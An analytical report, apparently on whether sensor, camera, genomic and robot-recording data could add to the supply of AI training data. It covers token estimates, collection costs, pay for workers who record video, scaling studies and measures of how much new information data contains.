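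Most watch data also lacks any record of what the wearer was doing or whether they later fell ill. Research projects can supply this information. About 100,000 volunteers in UK Biobank, a British health study, wore a motion sensor for a week between 2013 and 2015, and researchers can link the readings to medical records. These links have made the data useful to medical researchers, but at one token a second the collection comes to 0.06 trillion tokens, which would be too small to matter for training a frontier model.

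Some sensors, such as electricity, gas and water meters, each produce very little data. A billion smart meters taking a reading every half hour would produce about 18 trillion tokens a year, if each reading counted as one token. Even these readings are sensitive, because they can show when a family is away from home.

Data from industrial machines raises fewer personal privacy issues. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (2025) describes specialised models that developers already train on raw vibration, sound and temperature readings from many machines. Pre-training needs no labels, since a model can learn by predicting missing or later readings. Developers do need some labels afterwards, for instance to teach the model to recognise a worn bearing, and serious failures are rare, so there are few examples of them to label.

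Industrial sites have long recorded more data than they use. In 2015, the consulting firm McKinsey described an oil rig where operators examined only about 1% of the data from 30,000 sensors. Companies often regard such data as trade secrets because it can reveal how much a plant produces and how well its processes work. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has given users of connected machines the right to obtain the data and pass it on. It also requires manufacturers to have a contract with the user before they use non-personal readings. An AI developer could therefore buy industrial data legally, but would have to negotiate with many firms, each with different machines and formats.

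### Genomes and automated laboratories

DNA sequencing is a useful test of forecasts about scientific data. In *Big Data: Astronomical or Genomical?* (2015), Stephens and colleagues predicted that by 2025 genome data would need 2 to 40 exabytes of new storage a year (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). They had good reason to expect rapid growth, since sequencing output grew 3.3-fold a year between 2008 and 2015, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. That is faster than AI training sets grew later.

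That pace did not last. The main public archive of raw DNA sequences grew roughly 35% a year, from 3.6 quadrillion letters in 2015 to about 50 quadrillion at the end of 2023. UK Biobank sequenced the complete genomes of about 490,000 people, one of the largest projects of its kind, and the data took up 27.5 petabytes. At that size per genome, laboratories would have to sequence 36 million people a year to reach even the low end of the forecast. Nobody publishes a complete worldwide count, because hospitals and companies keep many genomes private, but the largest known projects are far below that number.

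The archive's 50 quadrillion letters would make more than 6,000 trillion tokens, at 2 bits a letter and 16 bits a token. Most of this is repetition, because sequencing machines read each stretch of DNA dozens of times to correct errors, and any two people share about 99.9% of their DNA. Evo 2, a large DNA model from 2025, was trained on 9.3 trillion letters from many species, or little more than 1 trillion text tokens. Epoch AI likewise expects protein sequences and medical data to be valuable but too scarce to add much to the total stock.

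Human genomes are also among the most strictly protected kinds of data. European law treats genetic data like health data, and a person's genome reveals information about relatives who never gave consent. UK Biobank admits only approved researchers, who must do most of their work on its computing platform. DNA from bacteria and plants has fewer restrictions, which partly explains why Evo 2's training data could draw freely on so many species, although for safety reasons it left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms.

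Automated laboratories produce much less data, but they record exactly what caused each result. The drug company Recursion has said its robots can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, photographing cells after switching off a gene or adding a chemical. If each experiment yields one picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, a year at that rate would produce about 0.16 trillion tokens. Recursion owns the pictures and has published only some of them.

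Hidary argues that running thousands of laboratory robots is "not cost effective" and recommends simulating experiments instead. He has a commercial interest in this view because he runs SandboxAQ, which sells such simulations. Still, the token counts suggest that no developer would build robot laboratories just to get more data. These laboratories make sense when their experiments can answer a question that existing data cannot.

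### How much could a developer use?

The table puts the yearly volumes side by side. They are upper limits on what the sensors record, before any losses.

| Source | Assumption | Trillion tokens a year | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security cameras | 1 billion, always recording | 690,000 | Scattered ownership, overwriting, privacy |
| Smartwatches | 500 million, one token a second | 16,000 | Consent for health data |
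| Tesla cars | 8 million cars, an hour a day | 1,850 | One owner, which keeps only selected clips |
| Smart meters | 1 billion, a reading every half hour | 18 | Little information in each reading |
| Satellite photographs | All land daily, 3 metres a pixel | 2 | Low volume, clouds |
| Rubin Observatory | 1,000 images a night | 0.3 | Low volume |
| A large automated laboratory | 2.2 million experiments a week | 0.16 | Low volume, private ownership |

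The sources that are easiest to use are too small to matter for scaling, while the large ones consist mainly of recordings of people. Security cameras show what happens when the missing factors go back into the formula. Suppose that owners keep 2% of the footage, in line with IDC's estimate for all data, and that developers can obtain legal permission for 1% of what remains. Suppose also that 8% of that is worth training on, the most that NVIDIA could have kept from the footage for its first Cosmos models:

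690,000 trillion × 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.08 ≈ 11 trillion tokens a year

This is less than Llama 3's training set, and adding it to the effective stock of text would delay a shortage by about two weeks. The 1% is a guess. With permission to use 10%, the supply would be 110 trillion tokens a year and the delay would be about four months. Keeping more footage would help just as much, but somebody would have to pay for storage before knowing whether the owners and the people on film will agree to let the footage be used. A developer that has to pay for storage and ask for permission anyway may prefer to pay people to record the activities it wants a model to learn.

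## How fast is purpose-made recording of people and robots growing?

Robot developers already pay people to make such recordings because they started with almost no data. Text, images and code had accumulated online for decades before anyone trained a model on them, but robots had no comparable "internet of physical experience", as Lorica (2026) puts it in *Something changed in how AI gets fed*. The model that controls a robot, called a policy, takes in camera images and an instruction and predicts the robot's next movements. To learn by imitation, it needs examples that pair camera images with precise measurements of how the hands or motors then moved. Online video shows people moving but doesn't include those measurements.

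The largest collections have grown about fourfold a year, from under 4,000 hours in 2022 to more than a million in August 2026. They have grown faster than training sets for language models, but from a tiny base. At 22 tokens a second, a million hours of video is about 80 billion tokens, a third as much as Harvard's scanned library books. People upload more than a million hours of video to TikTok every day.

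### Three ways to record physical work

The most direct method is remote control. An operator steers a robot through a task while the robot stores its camera images and the position of every joint, so the data fits the robot exactly. But the operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, sees the scene poorly and works with a delay. The robotics company Generalist says this makes the movements slow and less fluid. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared 100-hour samples and found about 45,000 separate action sequences in video of people, but only about 8,000 in remote-control data.

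Remote control is also expensive. Ma and colleagues put even a low-cost station at about $20,000, and *AoE* (2026) puts setups with industrial arms at more than $50,000. Operators in the United States earn $20 to $50 an hour before overheads, according to vendor figures in Robotics Center's *Why Cost Transparency Matters*.

The most detailed accounts of output come from China. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* uses figures from AgiBot, a robot maker that runs a large recording facility with at least one operator for every robot. A reporter watched one busy station record about 200 clips in a day. At 10.7 seconds each, that is 36 minutes of usable data. But averaged over nine months and about 100 robots, the facility produced only 6.6 minutes per robot per day, because robots break down and staff rebuild the scenes. This average is uncertain, since it relies on what an executive told reporters.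 Wages and wear on the robot come to 740 to 890 yuan per usable hour at the busy station's rate, and 3,990 to 4,800 yuan at the average rate. Buyers pay 500 to 1,000 yuan (roughly $70 to $140), so many of these facilities may be selling at a loss.

The second method records people. A worker wears a head-mounted camera, and software estimates where the hands are in each frame. This captures natural movement in real homes and workplaces, but the estimated finger positions are noisy, and a camera can't measure how hard a hand presses. Gloves with sensors record finger movements precisely. A person can also use a hand-held gripper with a camera, which works like a pair of tongs. It records movements that suit a simple robot, but doesn't capture most of what fingers can do. *AoE* prices the grippers at $300 to $800 and headsets or gloves at over $2,000.

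Wearing a camera yields far more data per worker than operating a robot. Micro1, which supplies AI training data, expects each person who records for it to submit at least 10 hours of video a week, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*. That is about 500 hours a year. A robot operator working 250 days would produce between 27 and 150 usable hours at AgiBot's two rates.

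Robots can also record their own work. The company Dyna Robotics sends sensor data from its robots to a model that labels successes and errors, according to Sacra's *Dyna Robotics*. In one test, a robot folded more than 800 napkins in 24 hours. Sacra's *1X Prioritizes Fleet Learning Over Manufacturing* reports that the company 1X expects to steer its home robot remotely for much of its early use, which turns paid housework into labelled data.

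This method captures the robot's real mistakes, which recordings of skilled people lack, but only on tasks people already trust robots to attempt. It could become the largest source if robots sell well. Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day would record 73 million hours a year, or about 6 trillion tokens, though much of it would be as repetitive as the 800 napkins.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Price of an hour |
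|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Exact robot movements | Natural speed, the operator's sense of touch | $70 to $140 for usable data in China |
| Cameras on people | Natural movement in many places | Force, touch, exact finger positions | Just over $2 in pay in India |
| Robots at work | Everything the robot senses, including failures | Tasks robots can't yet do | Mostly a by-product |

At these prices, a million tokens cost about $30 from a head camera and $900 to $1,800 from a remote-controlled robot. Head-camera video is therefore cheaper per token than scanned second-hand books, before counting the cost of equipment, checking and processing.

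### From thousands of hours to a million

The early collections were mostly academic projects. For Ego4D, 931 people in nine countries wore cameras in daily life and recorded 3,670 hours, about four hours each. Fifty people spent a year collecting 350 hours for DROID, a robot dataset. Open X-Embodiment pooled 60 existing robot datasets but totalled only 2,000 to 3,000 hours.

Companies then began collecting on a larger scale. In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of recordings, with over 10,000 more arriving each week. Generalist compared this with the largest robot datasets. When it announced its next model, however, it said that the recordings came from people wearing low-cost devices and that pre-training had used no robot data.

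Other groups built smaller collections of first-person video. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by NVIDIA researchers, used 20,854 hours, and *DreamDojo* (2026) used 44,000. In August 2026, Dyna Robotics (2026) announced that it had trained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours and was aiming for 10 million.

| Date | Collection | Hours | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Ego4D | 3,670 | Cameras on people |
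| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 to 3,000 | Robots, 60 datasets pooled |
| 2024 | DROID | 350 | Robots under remote control |
| March 2025 | AgiBot World | 2,976 | 100 robots under remote control |
| November 2025 | GEN-0 | 270,000 | Mainly devices worn by people |
| February 2026 | EgoScale | 20,854 | Cameras on people |
| February 2026 | DreamDojo | 44,000 | First-person video |
| April 2026 | GEN-1 | 500,000 | Devices worn by people |
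| By June 2026 | Egocentric-100K | 100,405 | Cameras on 14,228 factory workers |
| August 2026 | DYNA-2 | Over 1,000,000 | First-person video |

Nearly all of the growth comes from recordings of people. Ma and colleagues estimate that all public robot data totals about 20,000 hours, even on a generous count. Some of the video of people may not be new. Dyna didn't say in its announcement who filmed its million hours, and HumanNet, a dataset of the same size, was compiled from video already on the web.

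According to its two announcements, Generalist's collection grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months. That is about 10,600 hours a week, which matches the rate the company gave in November. At that rate, the collection would only about double in the following year, so the company would have to keep speeding up to match the 2.4-fold growth of language-model training sets.

If the fourfold trend continued, the largest collection would still need about 13 years to catch up with those training sets, which should reach about 58 trillion tokens in 2026 if they keep growing at their historical rate. The fourfold trend also combines university projects with company totals, which makes it a weak basis for predicting more than a year or two ahead.

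### How 1,940 hours became 18,561

Human video needs a lot of work before a robot can learn from it. A person's arms look different from a robot's and hide different parts of the scene, and *EgoEngine* (2026) points out that a robot often can't physically carry out a movement copied straight from a hand. One solution is to edit the video so that a robot appears to do the work. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on a large scale in *Ego2Robot*, turning about 1,940 hours of first-person video into 18,561 hours of robot-format data. Their software works in five steps:

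1. It locates 21 points on each hand and reduces them to a gripper with two fingers. The thumb becomes one finger, and a point between the tips of the index and middle fingers becomes the other. The distance between the two sets how far the gripper opens.
2. It smooths the path of the hand, and training later slows it by a factor of 1.7 to 4, because people move faster than remote-controlled robots.
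3. It erases the person's arms from the picture and fills in the background.
4. It searches for a place where the robot could stand and still reach as much of the path as possible.
5. It calculates the joint angles, draws the robot from the camera's viewpoint and pastes it into the scene, behind any object that is closer to the camera.

The software repeats this for 15 models of robot arm. Fifteen copies of 1,940 hours would be 29,100 hours, so the filters seem to have discarded about a third, including clips with impossible poses or sudden jumps. The surviving copies of a clip all show the same kitchen, cup and hand movement. The conversion adds facts about the shape and reach of 15 robots, which engineers already knew, and discards most of the finger movement.

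Wang and colleagues measured what each part contributes by training policies without any robot recordings and then fine-tuning them on 50 simulated tasks. Policies trained on the original video succeeded in 28.1% of attempts under varied conditions. Converting the video for one robot raised this to 31.7%. Converting it for all 15 robots produced many times as much video but raised the success rate only to 33.5%. Adding the original video to the converted copies gave a larger gain, to 37.3%, perhaps because the original keeps detail that the editing removed.

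The converted data helps when developers mix it with robot recordings. In a comparison where every policy trained on the same number of frames, an equal mix raised success with unfamiliar objects from 29.3% to 39.6%, though success on one robot arm, the Franka, fell from 7.0% to 5.3%. The 18,561 hours are therefore useful for training, but a figure nearer 1,940 hours is a better estimate of the data supply.

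Other methods keep more of the original information. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes editing a robot into the video from rebuilding the whole scene in 3D and filming it again from the robot's viewpoint. Some newer systems check footage during recording. One of them, EgoAERO, determines whether a clip should be kept, repaired or re-recorded, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

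### Do more hours make better robots?

More hours of recording help, but experiments suggest that variety matters more. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) describes people using hand-held grippers to demonstrate two tasks, pouring water and placing a computer mouse on its pad, in up to 32 places and with up to 32 objects. The researchers trained policies on different subsets of the demonstrations and tested them only with new places or objects. Across the project, they collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 robot trials.

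Performance rose roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects. Policies trained on demonstrations with eight objects scored above 0.8 out of 1 on new objects, and those trained with 32 scored above 0.9. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping, and using half of them gave about the same result as using all of them. The researchers recommend recording 50 demonstrations in each of about 32 places, with a different object in each place. Four people collected this much data for two further tasks in one afternoon, and the resulting policies succeeded about 90% of the time in new places. However, each policy learned only one task, so a general-purpose robot would need many times as much varied data.

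Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of hours by pre-training on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of human video. They then trained each policy on robot demonstrations of five delicate tasks, including unscrewing bottle caps and moving liquid with a syringe. Average task completion rose from 0.30 to 0.71. The error in predicting human hand movements fell along an almost perfectly straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours:

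L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

Zheng and colleagues define D as hours, but the formula then gives an impossible negative error above about 3,000 hours. It makes sense if D is in thousands of hours, which gives an error of 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000. The error would then reach zero at around 3 million hours, so the line has to flatten before that point. *Motus2* (2026) reports a similar straight line for video from paired cameras, also between 2,000 and 20,000 hours.

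Even with the human video, most of the five tasks needed 100 remote-control demonstrations. Policies could learn a new task from one robot demonstration and 100 by people, but only after extra training on 50 hours of people wearing sensor gloves and 4 hours of robots doing the same kinds of task. When Zheng and colleagues trained on wrist movements alone, without finger detail, the robot often held tools too weakly or closed its hand too soon. That is a problem for conversions that reduce the hand to a gripper.

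Ma and colleagues compared pre-training on human video with pre-training on robot data, using up to 5,000 hours of each. They then trained every model on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. On tasks in those demonstrations, the two sources worked about equally well. On 25 new tasks, the error fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204 as human video increased from 100 to 5,000 hours, but it stayed near 0.025 with robot data. The comparison somewhat favours human video, because Ma and colleagues picked their 5,000 hours of video for variety from a collection of a million hours, while the robot data came from existing datasets, mostly recorded in laboratories.

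In the paper's abstract, robots pre-trained on human video succeeded in 90% of trials with unfamiliar objects, against 0% for robots with no pre-training on human or robot actions. The paper includes no matching trial for robots pre-trained on robot data, so these rates don't show how human video compares with robot data.

In *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026), performance on four robot tasks rose with every addition of human video, up to the full 7,831 hours, while robot data was held constant. Longer training does not explain the gain, because every model trained for the same number of steps, with the smaller datasets repeated to fill them.

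Dyna has tested by far the widest range of dataset sizes. According to *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the average score on 14 tasks was 20% after pre-training on 1,000 hours, 28% after 10,000, 45% after 100,000 and 53% after a million. One task, turning a key in a lockbox, stayed at 0% up to 100,000 hours, then jumped to 90% at a million. If that task is one of the 14 and the score is a simple average, it accounts for more than 6 of the 8 points gained between 100,000 and a million hours, and the other 13 tasks gained less than 2 points each on average.

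In its announcement, Dyna calls its result the first human-to-robot scaling law, although Zheng and colleagues had published one six months earlier. Dyna also says performance improves without plateauing, which is true of the average but may not hold for most of the tasks.

Generalist's GEN-1 model averaged 99% on tasks where GEN-0 had averaged 64%, using about an hour of robot data for each task. This is more impressive as engineering than as evidence about the effect of more data, because Generalist improved its training methods as well as nearly doubling the data. In earlier experiments, Generalist found that the quality and variety of data mattered more than volume, and that models with 1 billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data while those with 6 or 7 billion kept improving.

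### Who does the recording, and for how much?

Pay for this recording work varies widely. In 2024 Tesla advertised up to $48 an hour for people to wear motion-capture suits and virtual-reality headsets (Fortune, 2024). Applicants had to be between 5 foot 7 and 5 foot 11, presumably to match the company's humanoid robot. According to *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026), a woman in Chennai earns 250 rupees an hour, just over $2, for strapping a phone to her head and filming herself slicing mangoes. She considers this good money for housework she would do anyway.

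NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a 40-year-old packer at a textile factory in Karur, India, who was wearing a camera at work for the third time. She learned from the NPR reporter that the footage was meant to train robots. She earns $90 a month, or about 40 cents an hour, for working six days a week. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers wear such cameras, and that many fear surveillance, job loss and a lack of legal protection.

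Even workers who know why they are being filmed may not feel free to refuse their employer. Factory filming is cheap because the employer already pays for the work, so requiring informed consent and separate pay would raise the price. Filming would probably still cost much less than recording robots under remote control. At $10 an hour, wages for a million hours would come to $10 million, a small expense for a large AI company.

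Demand for these recordings now extends beyond robot makers. Memories.ai, a start-up that pays gig workers to film physical work from their own viewpoint, says its customers include three frontier AI labs (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*).

### Could mass recording match the stock of text?

By the time training uses it all, the effective stock of public text should be about 400 trillion tokens. Matching that with video at 22 tokens a second would take:

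400 trillion ÷ (22 × 3,600) ≈ 5 billion hours

Five billion hours is 5,000 times the size of Dyna's collection and about twice all the footage on YouTube. Ten million people recording eight hours a day would produce that much in about two months, and at the Chennai rate their pay would total $10 billion to $15 billion. If the largest collection kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach 5 billion hours in about six years.

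By this calculation, recording yields tokens far faster than writing, since the same ten million people would need a whole year to write 6 trillion. But the calculation counts a recorded hour of washing up as nearly equal to a novel. Lorica reports that Dyna raised its processing capacity from 14,000 to 440,000 hours of recordings a week, but even at the higher rate it would need more than 200 years to process 5 billion hours.

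Robotics may need much less. The executive who runs AgiBot's data collection estimates that a robot model as broadly capable as GPT-3.5 was with text would need around 100 million hours of data, according to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*. This is a rough guess from someone who sells such data. Two hundred thousand people could record that much in a year by working 10 hours a week, for several hundred million dollars at the Chennai rate. The recordings would amount to 8 trillion tokens, about half the size of Llama 3's training set.

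The best-known call for much larger-scale data collection is *A Stargate for Data*, a July 2026 essay named after OpenAI's data-centre project. Its author, Will DePue, had left OpenAI a couple of months earlier, according to MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*. DePue argues that data deserves the same "civilizational ambition" as computing power, and predicts that AI labs will spend more than $100 billion a year on it by 2030. The essay puts current spending with outside suppliers at about $7 billion a year, so spending would have to roughly double every year to reach that level.

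Both figures cover all kinds of training data, and filming people at work is only a small part of DePue's plan. DePue proposes a census of what data exists and what is missing, then a prediction of what models in 2030 will still do badly, so that collectors know what to look for. Other suggestions are to buy whole companies for their records, run others at a loss for the data they produce, and persuade important firms to stop deleting files. Much of what DePue wants to capture is knowledge that people have never written down, such as how an organisation really handles an unusual case.

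Money may not be enough to obtain such knowledge. One reader of the essay replied that if it becomes scarce and valuable, the companies that own it have every reason to keep it from the labs. The reader added that many publishers that sold training rights to OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 have come to regret it.

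## Is the limit the amount of data or how much of it is new?

If most new data repeats what models can already predict, developers could have plenty of tokens but too little new information for models to learn from. This risk is smaller for ordinary web text, because scaling laws already reflect how repetitive that text is. For cameras and other repetitive sources, token counts can greatly overstate how much there is to learn.

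### Why doesn't entropy measure novelty?

The usual measure of information is entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. An event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so a rare event carries more than a common one. Entropy is the average over all possible events:

H = Σ p × log2(1/p)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. Redundancy is the part of a message that a reader could have predicted. Shannon later estimated that English carries about 1 bit per letter. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry 4.75 bits, so by his estimate English is nearly 80% redundant.

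Entropy is low for a recording that never changes, as a measure of novelty should be, but it is misleadingly high for noise. The static on an untuned television has about the highest entropy a picture can have, because every dot is independent of the others. Yet a model trained on static for a year would predict the next dot no better than on the first day. A useful measure of novelty has to count only what a model can't yet predict but could learn to.

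### Measuring what a model could learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that makes this separation. Suppose you want to send somebody a dataset in as few bits as possible. You could send a program that captures the patterns in the data, followed by corrections for everything the program fails to predict. A longer program can capture more patterns, which leaves fewer corrections to send. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues look for the program P that minimises the total:

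length of P + average of log2(1/P(X))

Here P(X) is the probability the program assigns to the data X. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. For television static, the best program is very short, since it only has to specify that every dot is random. Static therefore has almost no epiplexity, however long the recording is. The time limit matters because an encrypted file looks like noise to anyone without enough computing time to break the encryption.

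Finzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that a fixed rule updates step by step. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the pattern repeats, and the models soon predicted it perfectly. Under rule 30 the result looks random, and the models never improved. Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide, and the models kept improving as they trained. The three rules are about equally simple to write down, but only rule 54 produces data with much for a model to learn.

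A training run gives a rough estimate of epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues plot the loss as the model sees more data, then take the area between the curve and its final level. The area is zero if the loss never falls, and small if it drops at once and stays flat. This quick method usually gives values several times higher than a more rigorous one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order. For a trillion tokens of each modality, text scored highest. Video scored below images of the same resolution, probably because each frame repeats most of the one before.

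When the loss follows a scaling law, the area has a simple formula. With unlimited compute, a dataset of D tokens has an epiplexity of:

S = β/(1 − β) × B × D^(1 − β)

The scaling law has two data constants, B and β, with corrected Chinchilla values of 2,085 and 0.37. Using these values and converting to bytes, a trillion tokens of text have about 8 gigabytes of learnable structure, and 100 trillion tokens have about 150 gigabytes. A hundred times as much text therefore contains only about 18 times as much to learn.

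A dataset's novelty for a model is the structure the model could still learn from it, given what it already knows. Finzi and colleagues define a conditional version of epiplexity that could measure this, but they don't apply it to pre-trained models. Their measure also counts structure whether or not it is useful, so a dataset could score highly for teaching a model the layout of spam pages.

Even the order of the data affects how much models can learn from it. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games written in two ways. When the final position came before the moves, the games were harder to predict, but the models learned more from them and were later better at judging who was winning.

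### A corridor, a news event and a rare disease

A fixed camera in an empty corridor produces about 690 million tokens a year. Electrical noise makes every pixel flicker slightly, which gives the raw footage high entropy, but nobody can predict the flicker. A model could learn the rest within days, so the later footage contains almost nothing new, apart from the few seconds when something unusual happens.

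A thousand news reports of one event, at 800 words each, come to about a million tokens. The first few reports contain most of the facts, and later ones add some details and quotations. After that, what remains unpredictable to a model is mainly the exact wording, and most of that is random. A model may need to see a fact several times before it remembers it, so a few dozen of the reports could be worth including, but not all thousand.

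The record of a patient with a rare disease might have 2,000 tokens. A model can't reliably learn much from one record, because it doesn't show which symptoms come from the disease and which are particular to the patient. Fifty records could reveal the pattern, and they would total 100,000 tokens, as many as the corridor camera produces in 76 minutes. But the loss is an average over all tokens, so learning to recognise the disease would hardly change it. A developer who selects data only by its effect on average loss could easily discard these records.

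### What is another pass over the same data worth?

Repeated passes are the simplest case of training on data with no new content. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured their value by training more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters. They fitted this law:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and D' is the amount of fresh data that would be equally useful. The constant R* is about 15, which means that each repeat is worth roughly one-fifteenth less than the one before. Four passes contain three repeats, so they are worth:

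1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) ≈ 3.7 datasets

| Passes | Worth in datasets of fresh data | Worth of one more pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.53 |
| 16 | 10.5 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 14.9 | 0.07 |

Under this law, repeated passes over a dataset never help more than a single pass over 16 times as much new data. Villalobos and colleagues capped this multiplier at 5 for the stock of web text, which corresponds to between five and six passes.

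The experiments support the law best for small numbers of passes. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. But with 44 passes, the loss started to rise partway through training. Under the law, an extra pass never raises the loss, so it can't describe this rise.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports the same rise in a 300-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on 200 million tokens. It also notes that Muennighoff and colleagues left most such runs out of their fit. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that a scaling law in which model size and data interact fits runs with repeated data much better than the standard formula.

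The most detailed revision comes from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They compared each run on repeated data with two runs on fresh data, one with the same number of unique tokens and one with the same compute. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, so a second pass is almost free of loss. Later passes lost value faster than the 2023 law predicts. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, on average, was:

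R_c ≈ 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24

The formula's token count includes repeats. At 100 tokens per parameter, the ratio Villalobos and colleagues expect for frontier models, it gives about eight passes. Each of the seven repeats is worth half a dataset, so the eight passes are worth 4.5 datasets, compared with 6.6 under the 2023 law. Villalobos and colleagues' multiplier of 3 to 5 therefore still looks reasonable, although developers would need more passes to reach the top of that range.

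Larger models may benefit less from repeated data. On a fixed set of a billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. They attribute this to the larger model having fewer unique tokens per parameter. When they increased the data along with the model, the best number of passes hardly changed.

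Applying these results to frontier models is risky. Chai and Xiong also fitted a formula for how much repetition harms training, using models with at most 361 million parameters. Extended to a model with 20 trillion parameters, the formula implies that training on 100 trillion tokens four times would give a worse result than training on them once. The formula probably doesn't hold so far outside the range it was fitted on, but this leaves real doubt about how much repetition can add to the stock of text.

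### Why would distinct content grow more slowly than volume?

Some things turn up in data all the time, and a great many turn up hardly ever. This unevenness is the basis of an argument that developers will run short of novelty before they run short of tokens. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give a version that is easy to follow step by step:

1. Predicting text requires many separate facts and skills, and their frequencies follow a long-tailed distribution. The k-th most common one is needed with probability p_k, which is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).
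2. Training data is a random sample, so it contains the common ones again and again.
3. A model needs at least τ examples to learn each one.
4. With D examples in total, the rarest item the model can learn is the n-th, where D × p_n = τ. Solving for n shows that the number of items learned grows as (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)).

The exponent 1/(α+1) is less than 1, so the number of things learned grows more slowly than the data. If α is 1, the exponent is 0.5, and a model learns only ten times as much from a hundred times as much data. In that case, a million random statements would mention about 1,400 different facts, and 100 million would mention about 14,000. By then, only about one statement in 14,500 would contain a new fact.

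Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021) derives a scaling law from an even simpler model, in which a learner makes a mistake only on items it has never seen. Dębowski's *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from word frequencies. Zipf's law describes their long tail and, under certain conditions, implies Heaps' law, which says that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length. The exponent is about 0.8 for texts of a million words, so a text ten times longer has about six times as many different words.

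Dębowski connects words to facts by imagining a text in which every statement names a fact and gives its content. Only the first mention of a fact adds information. Real language is not a list of independent facts, as Dębowski acknowledges, so the step from Heaps' law to the amount of information in a text is the weakest part of this derivation. Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, tries to explain why so many kinds of data would have long tails.

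Michaud and colleagues tested their theory with an artificial dataset of 500 small tasks with long-tailed frequencies. Their networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least frequent, each one quite suddenly, but the average loss across tasks fell smoothly. In real language models, however, predictions of most tokens improved gradually as the models grew, which suggests that each prediction depends on many skills at once.

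The right exponent for real text is uncertain. The table gives four estimates, with the corrected Chinchilla fit supplying the middle two.

| Basis of the estimate | Exponent | Distinct content from 100 times more data |
|---|---|---|
| An early estimate from very short texts | 0.5 | 10 times |
| How fast loss falls with data | 0.63 | 18 times |
| How fast loss falls with model size | 0.74 | 30 times |
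| Heaps' law, for texts of a million words | 0.8 | 40 times |

If the theory of Michaud and colleagues were right, the middle two rows would agree. They don't, so the theory is at best approximate. The popular example, in which 100 times as much data yields 10 times as much distinct content, is at the pessimistic end.

### Does the long tail make text run out sooner?

Slow growth in distinct content doesn't by itself bring a shortage of text forward, because it affects demand as well as supply. Scaling laws come from training on ordinary text with all its repetition, and the 400 trillion tokens that a run of 5e28 FLOP requires are tokens of that kind. If distinct content grows as D^0.63 and training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, the demand for distinct content grows by only 2.4^0.63, or 1.74-fold. A stock k times as large contains k^0.63 times as much distinct content. The delay is therefore:

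t = ln(k^0.63) / ln(2.4^0.63) = ln(k) / ln(2.4)

The exponent cancels out, so the delay is the same as before. The long tail explains why each doubling of the data helps less than the last, but the scaling law already includes those shrinking gains.

The argument is much stronger for a source that is more repetitive than web text or overlaps with it, because novelty then becomes the limit before volume does. Suppose camera footage made the stock of tokens 100 times larger but only doubled the distinct content. The delay would be 5.3 years counting tokens, but only ln(2)/ln(1.74), or about 1.3 years, counting distinct content.

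Web data could also be a problem if a very large collection is more repetitive than the smaller samples researchers used to derive the scaling laws.

### How repetitive is the web?

Exact copies are common and easy to remove. Muennighoff and colleagues took a dataset of about 178 billion tokens and removed every document that shared a run of 100 characters with another, which cut the dataset by 88% to 21 billion tokens. Models trained on four passes over the remaining text did no better on a range of language tasks than models trained on the original data. Some of the discarded text may still have been useful, since a shared phrase or legal notice was enough to remove a whole document.

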